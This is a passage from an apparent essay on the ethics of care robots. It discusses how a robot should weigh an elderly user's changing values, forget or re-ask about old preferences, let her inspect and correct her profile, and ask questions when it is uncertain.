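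Harm to the user herself is harder to handle. If the robot never overrides her, it may help her to neglect herself, and if it overrides her often, it imposes its views on her as a relative might. The Andersons' care software suggests a possible limit. It notifies a doctor or nurse when a patient will be harmed or lose a significant benefit by skipping a medicine. If she would miss only a small benefit, her refusal stands. Misselhorn objects that the software applies the same rule to everyone, but a designer could use the rule only for serious harm and rely on the user's profile for the rest.

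Values also change. Misselhorn points out that people weigh things differently at different stages of life and can't easily foresee how they will feel when they are older. A woman of 72 may tell her robot never to check on her at night, then fall in the bathroom at 77 and want it to look in every hour. If the robot gives all her decisions equal weight, her new decisions will take another five years to count as much as the old ones. If it halves the weight of each decision every six months, her new decisions will make up half the total weight after about six months.

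A robot that forgets faster can also lose important evidence, because the age of a piece of evidence is a poor measure of how much it still matters to her. She may have said only once, after a long talk with her daughter, that she doesn't want to go back to a certain hospital. A robot that forgets old evidence at a fixed rate would lose that statement while keeping a record of what she had for breakfast last week.

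A robot can also make change less likely. Suppose a widower drinks two whiskies every evening, and his robot learns to bring them at six. Before, he had to get up and fetch the bottle, which gave him a chance to reconsider. Now he has to refuse a drink that has already arrived, and the robot counts each whisky he accepts as further evidence that he wants one. His profile may have been accurate when the robot learned it, but the robot has since made the habit harder to break. This is a serious objection to the idea that following a person's values always increases their autonomy, because autonomy includes being able to change.

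### Inspection, correction and expiry

The override in Misselhorn's design helps only when the user is awake, notices the problem and has time to act. An unconscious woman, for example, can't override her robot's decision not to call for help. Most safeguards therefore have to work before the machine acts.

The most basic safeguard is to let the user inspect her profile. It would be better for the robot to describe what it will do than to show her value weights, such as 1.2 for autonomy and 0.8 for health, which would put her back in front of the ethical knob. It could tell her, "If you lie still for half an hour during the day, I will speak to you once. If you don't answer, I will call your daughter." She can judge that without any mathematics. The robot should show her the cases where small differences in the profile would change its behaviour, since in easy cases it would do the same thing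 for almost anyone.

Correcting one case can affect others. If she tells the robot to call her daughter sooner, it could raise the weight for health from 0.8 to 1.3. Health would then outweigh autonomy everywhere, and the robot might also start reporting her blood pressure to the clinic. Before saving a change, the robot should show her what else would change and ask whether she meant that too. If she meant only the one case, as she often will, it should store an exception and leave the weights alone.

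When part of a profile expires, the robot should usually ask about it again instead of deleting it. A robot that erased her wishes about the hospital after two years would fall back on a default she had never chosen. It could instead ask her from time to time whether the old answer still holds, and sooner after a fall, a bereavement or a new diagnosis. The widower's robot could, with his agreement, occasionally stop bringing the whisky for a week and see whether he asks for it. That would be better evidence of what he wants than another month of him accepting the glasses he is brought.

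The machine should also ask when it is uncertain and a mistake would matter. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that its user wants to be left alone, a wrong decision would do her 10 points of harm, and a question would do 1 point of harm by annoying her. Leaving her alone has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, so the robot should ask. If it were 95% sure, the expected harm would be 0.5 points and it should leave her alone. For a possible stroke, a mistake might do 1,000 points of harm, so the robot should ask even if it were 99% sure, because the expected harm would still be 10 points.

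The same test could improve the negotiation over the lift. When Bob's robot gives way by 14 points to 13, it could ask him whether he minds waiting. Memon and colleagues allow for this by letting their robots hand a decision back to the users, and two people in wheelchairs outside a lift can usually agree on who goes first.
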